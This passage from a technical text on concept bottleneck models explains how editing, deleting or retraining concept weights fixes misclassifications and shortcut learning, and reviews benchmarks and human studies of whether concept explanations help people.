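For errors of the last type, Oikarinen and colleagues pick one concept, add an amount $\Delta w$ to its weight for the correct class and subtract the same amount from its weight for the predicted class. On an image where the concept's score is $c_k$, this moves the gap between the two classes by $2\,\Delta w\,c_k$. If the wrong class leads by $\Delta a$ and the correct class should end up ahead by $m$, the necessary change is

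$$\Delta w = \frac{\Delta a + m}{2\,c_k} .$$

The margin $m$ is typically between 0.2 and 2. The concept's score on the image is in the denominator of the weight change, so a high-scoring concept needs only a small change, which affects the predictions for other images less.

One of their edits concerned a hamper that the model misclassified as a shopping basket. The five highest-scoring concepts all related to baskets, rope or nets. The researchers chose "made of rope or string" because hampers are woven more often than shopping baskets. As an invented example, suppose the concept's score was 3, the shopping basket led by 1.3 and the target margin was 0.5. Then $\Delta w = (1.3 + 0.5)/(2 \times 3) = 0.3$.

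The same edit moves every other image by an amount that depends on that image's concept score. An image with a score of 1 for "made of rope or string" moves 0.6 points towards "hamper", while one with a score of −0.5 moves 0.3 points towards "shopping basket". Standardized concept scores average zero over the training images, so the edit doesn't change either class's average score on them. Weights show where an edit applies, but developers also need the concept scores to predict its effect. Oikarinen and colleagues advise checking each edit on validation data.

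Oikarinen and colleagues made five such edits to their ImageNet model, changing 10 of its roughly 4.5 million weights. The edits corrected 38 predictions and broke 17, which raised accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. The net gain of 21 images is 4.2% of the 500 validation images in the ten edited classes. This percentage is approximate because raising the weight for "hamper" can also affect pictures of a third class, such as a hammock. The researchers had already found these five edits to be beneficial, so a typical edit may help less. Changing a weight to fix one image can break predictions for others, as happened with these 17, while correcting a single score affects only that image.

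### Deleting weights by hand

A simpler global edit sets a concept's weight for one class to zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on MetaShift, a collection of photographs that lets researchers vary what appears alongside an object. In one of their ten scenarios, every training photograph of a table also showed a dog, while the test photographs of tables had no dogs. They deleted the weight that linked "dog" to "table" and measured accuracy on the test photographs, averaging over the scenarios:

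| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.6% |
| Delete the weight | 68.6% |
| Delete it and enlarge the class's remaining weights | 75.0% |
| Retrain on photographs like the test ones | 85.9% |

The third version helps because deleting a large positive weight puts the class at a disadvantage against the other classes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compensate by multiplying the remaining weights until the sum of absolute weights returns to its original value. This makes the result depend on the units of the concept scores. Suppose the deleted weight belongs to the dog concept and is 2, and the remaining weights add up to 4. The multiplier is then 1.5. If the developers had recorded the dog score at half the size, its weight would have been 4 and the multiplier 2. The two models make identical predictions before the edit but different ones after it. Deleting the weight without enlarging the others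 avoids this problem, because it removes the concept's contribution whatever the units.

In these scenarios the researchers knew which concept to delete. They then asked 30 volunteers, who were machine learning practitioners and researchers, to choose which concepts to delete in nine scenarios. For each scenario, the volunteers saw the classification task and the ten concepts with the most positive weights for the affected class, but not the model's accuracy before or after the deletions. They deleted 3.65 concepts on average and took about 34 seconds per scenario.

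Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number of concepts at random from the ten lowered it to 60.4%, so the gain came from the volunteers' judgement about which concepts belonged. A procedure that used the test photographs to choose the best deletions reached 74.0%, and retraining on such photographs reached 82.4%. Each of the 30 volunteers improved the model on average across the nine scenarios, and 26 improved it in at least six.

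This is good evidence that a list of weights can help people repair a model. Weights suit the task because deleting one affects every image, and the volunteers had to judge the model as a whole. But nobody in the study saw contributions, so it doesn't show that weights work better than contributions. The choice of ten concepts also depended on the scale of the scores, so the list could have left out an influential concept with large scores and a small weight. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that the weights may not reflect a concept's causal effect.

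The same volunteers' deletions also raised the accuracy of a hybrid model from 64.2% to 73.6%. This model adds a second predictor that works directly on the network's internal features. In the earlier experiment with known concepts, however, deletion and enlargement improved the hybrid by only 5.6 points, compared with over 9 for the plain model. The second predictor can still carry information about the dog after the concept's weight is removed.

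### Removing concepts and retraining

A concept's contribution predicts the effect of removing it only if the rest of the head stays the same. For example, in the model where red crest and red crown always have equal scores, their weights are 2 and 0. On a photograph where both scores are 3, removing the crest lowers the class score by 6, which is the crest's contribution. If the developers then retrain the head, the crown can get a weight of 2, which restores the 6 points. A concept with a large contribution may therefore be unnecessary once the head is retrained.

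The same thing can happen when people remove concepts because they are misleading. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) had six people remove such concepts from two kinds of model. For a post-hoc CBM, the users saw the full list of concept names. For PIP-Net, which uses typical image patches as concepts, they saw the patches. One of the datasets was Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and background where the model is least accurate.

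| Model and dataset | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | Removed, then CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |

Removal alone made the post-hoc CBM worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that this model, which has only about 10 to 30 concepts, had learned to use the shortcut instead of other useful concepts, so it had little left to predict from once the shortcut was removed. PIP-Net, which has 100 to 200 concepts, did better after removal. Removing concepts had helped a post-hoc CBM in the earlier study, but the volunteers there deleted weights for one class, whereas these users removed concepts from the whole model.

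After ordinary retraining, the model used the same shortcut through other concepts. On Waterbirds, "forest" and "tree" were among the top five concepts for landbirds before removal, and "bamboo" was in the top five after removal and retraining. For waterbirds, "water" appeared after users had removed concepts such as "lake" and "harbor".

CBDebug, the researchers' own method, changes the training data to prevent this. It first records how strongly each training image scores on the removed concepts. It then trains a small classifier to distinguish the real pairings of these scores with class labels from pairings in which the labels are shuffled. If the classifier gives an image a probability $\eta$ of coming from the shuffled set, the image gets the training weight

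$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta} .$$

A waterbird on a beach fits the usual pattern, so it might get $\eta = 0.2$ and a weight of 0.25, while a waterbird on grass might get $\eta = 0.8$ and a weight of 4. CBDebug also alters images that fit the pattern, for example by blending bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water, then retrains the model.

After this, the top five concepts on Waterbirds described only the birds, such as "duck-like body" and "iridescent bill". The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because, with the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, the standard deviation across the six sessions was about 16 percentage points, both for removal alone and for CBDebug. Changing the training weights without altering any images did slightly better there, at 55.6%.

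### Benchmarks and deletion tests

Some evaluations score global and local concept importance separately. *Concept-Based Explainable AI: Metrics and Benchmarks* (January 2025) compares a model's global concept importances with ground truth. For single images, it checks whether the highest-ranked concepts are present.

Both checks are useful for finding bad models, but they can penalize accurate explanations. If a model has learned to recognize waterbirds from beach backgrounds, an accurate explanation of its weights will disagree with any sensible ground truth about birds. An absent concept can also make a large and correct contribution, as when a low score for webbed feet raises the score for "cardinal".

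Deletion tests come closer to measuring faithfulness, since they compare an explanation with what the model does, but their outcome depends on what they delete. Removing a concept from one image changes the class score by that concept's contribution, so a ranking by contribution necessarily matches the result. Deleting the concept's weight from the head changes the class score on every image by the concept's contribution there, so the average absolute contribution best predicts the average size of the change. Even in this global test, ranking by weight alone can give the wrong order. In the earlier example with a rare crest and a common thick bill, the crest has the larger weight, but deleting the bill's weight changes the class score more on average.

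Researchers have tested both rankings by removing concepts, though not on the same models. In a pruning test, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the concepts with the five largest weights for each class. They also describe a test by Sun and colleagues that removes the concepts with the largest contributions and measures how quickly performance drops, as a sign of information leakage. A direct comparison would remove concepts from one model in each order and measure both the predicted class and its score.

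### Which explanations people prefer

Human studies of CBMs have mostly tested whether explanations look reasonable to people. Oikarinen and colleagues first asked crowdworkers whether concept names matched the images that scored highest on them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 4,505 concepts in their ImageNet model averaged 3.91, compared with 3.65 for automatically named neurons in the original network. This tests the names rather than the weights or contributions.

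In a second task, workers compared two explanations of the same correct prediction and chose the more reasonable one. Each explanation named the five concepts that contributed most, without the bars or the sizes of the contributions. The explanations included only concepts with a positive score and a positive weight, so workers never saw a "NOT" concept or any evidence against the prediction.

About 64% of responses favoured the label-free CBM over the original network, and 65% favoured it over a version of that network with a sparse head. These figures rose to 74% and 79% after the researchers excluded workers who had given inconsistent answers. Workers had little preference between the CBM's usual sparse head and a dense one. Oikarinen and colleagues had expected workers to prefer the sparse head, and their explanation for the result is convincing. The two heads often have similar top five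 concepts, but these account for perhaps 60–70% of the decision in the sparse model and only a few percent in the dense one. The display did not show this difference, so the two explanations could look equally good even though the dense model's explanation left out nearly all of the decision.

Srivastava and colleagues used the same kind of comparison for VLG-CBM, again showing the top five contributing concepts. Three workers compared the two models' explanations for each of 200 images on a scale from 1 (the other model's was strongly more reasonable) to 5 (VLG-CBM's was), with 3 meaning that the two were equal. VLG-CBM scored 3.33 against the label-free CBM's 2.67, with a standard deviation of 1.54. Against LM4CV, the scores were 3.38 and 2.62.

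These pairs of numbers make the preference look larger than it was, because workers gave one rating per comparison and the second score is 6 minus the first. The preference over the label-free CBM is 0.33 points above neutral, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. With 600 ratings, that is unlikely to be chance, but the ratings varied widely, even more than if workers had used all five answers equally often, which would have given a standard deviation of 1.41.

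A preference for an explanation doesn't show that it is faithful. Workers could compare the concept names with the picture, but they couldn't check whether the scores measured those concepts or how much of the class score the five concepts covered. Srivastava and colleagues left LaBo out of the study because its top five concepts account for so little of its predictions, but they included LM4CV, whose remaining concepts can subtract more than the top concept adds. VLG-CBM may also have had an advantage that has little to do with faithfulness. Its training ties each concept to particular species, so when it predicts the right species, its top concepts will tend to fit the bird even if the network didn't detect them in the image.

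### Whether concepts help people decide

A stricter test is whether people make better decisions with an explanation than without one. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 705 participants in total. In one, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, they sorted photographs of sparrows into two species, Le Conte's and Savannah. Each CBM used six concepts. Each participant saw 10 items, which the researchers chose so that the model was right on 8.

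The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays, except for the last 151 recruits in the sparrow experiment, whom they assigned to balance the groups. The first group had no help, and the second saw only the model's predicted class. The third also saw six boxes, blue for a concept the model had detected and grey for one it hadn't. The fourth could also click on a box to switch the concept and see whether the prediction changed. Instructions explained which class each concept pointed to, but no display included weights or contributions.

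| Display | Correct, emails | Correct, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted class and concepts, with clicking | 83% | 83% |

All three kinds of help improved accuracy on the emails, with no significant overall difference between them. Seeing the concepts helped when the model was wrong. On those emails, people who saw the concepts but couldn't click were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the predicted class. On the sparrows, only the two displays with concepts significantly improved accuracy over no help, but neither was significantly better than the predicted class alone.

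In the sparrow experiment, people switched 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. They were right more often on photographs where they clicked (88%) than on the others (79%), though that gap may partly reflect who chose to click and when. With the emails, where it was harder to tell whether a concept such as "operational tone" was present, clicking made no difference to accuracy.

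Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task is difficult, the concepts are easy to recognize and people interact with the model. This is plausible, though the two experiments differed in many ways. Clicking the boxes also seems to have made people slightly more sceptical of the model. In both experiments, people who used the boxes gave lower ratings of the model's ability to outperform a novice than people who saw only its prediction.

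The boxes left out much of the information that a contribution would have shown. The head received scores between −1 and 1, and a click replaced the score with 1 or −1. If a concept had a weight of 0.8, switching on a grey box with a score of −0.5 would add 1.2 points to the class score. With a score of −0.1, the same click would add only 0.88, although the box looked identical. The instructions warned that the same combination of boxes could lead to different predictions, because predictions also depend on how strongly the model detects each concept. Participants could explore those differences only by clicking, and about a third of those who could click never did.
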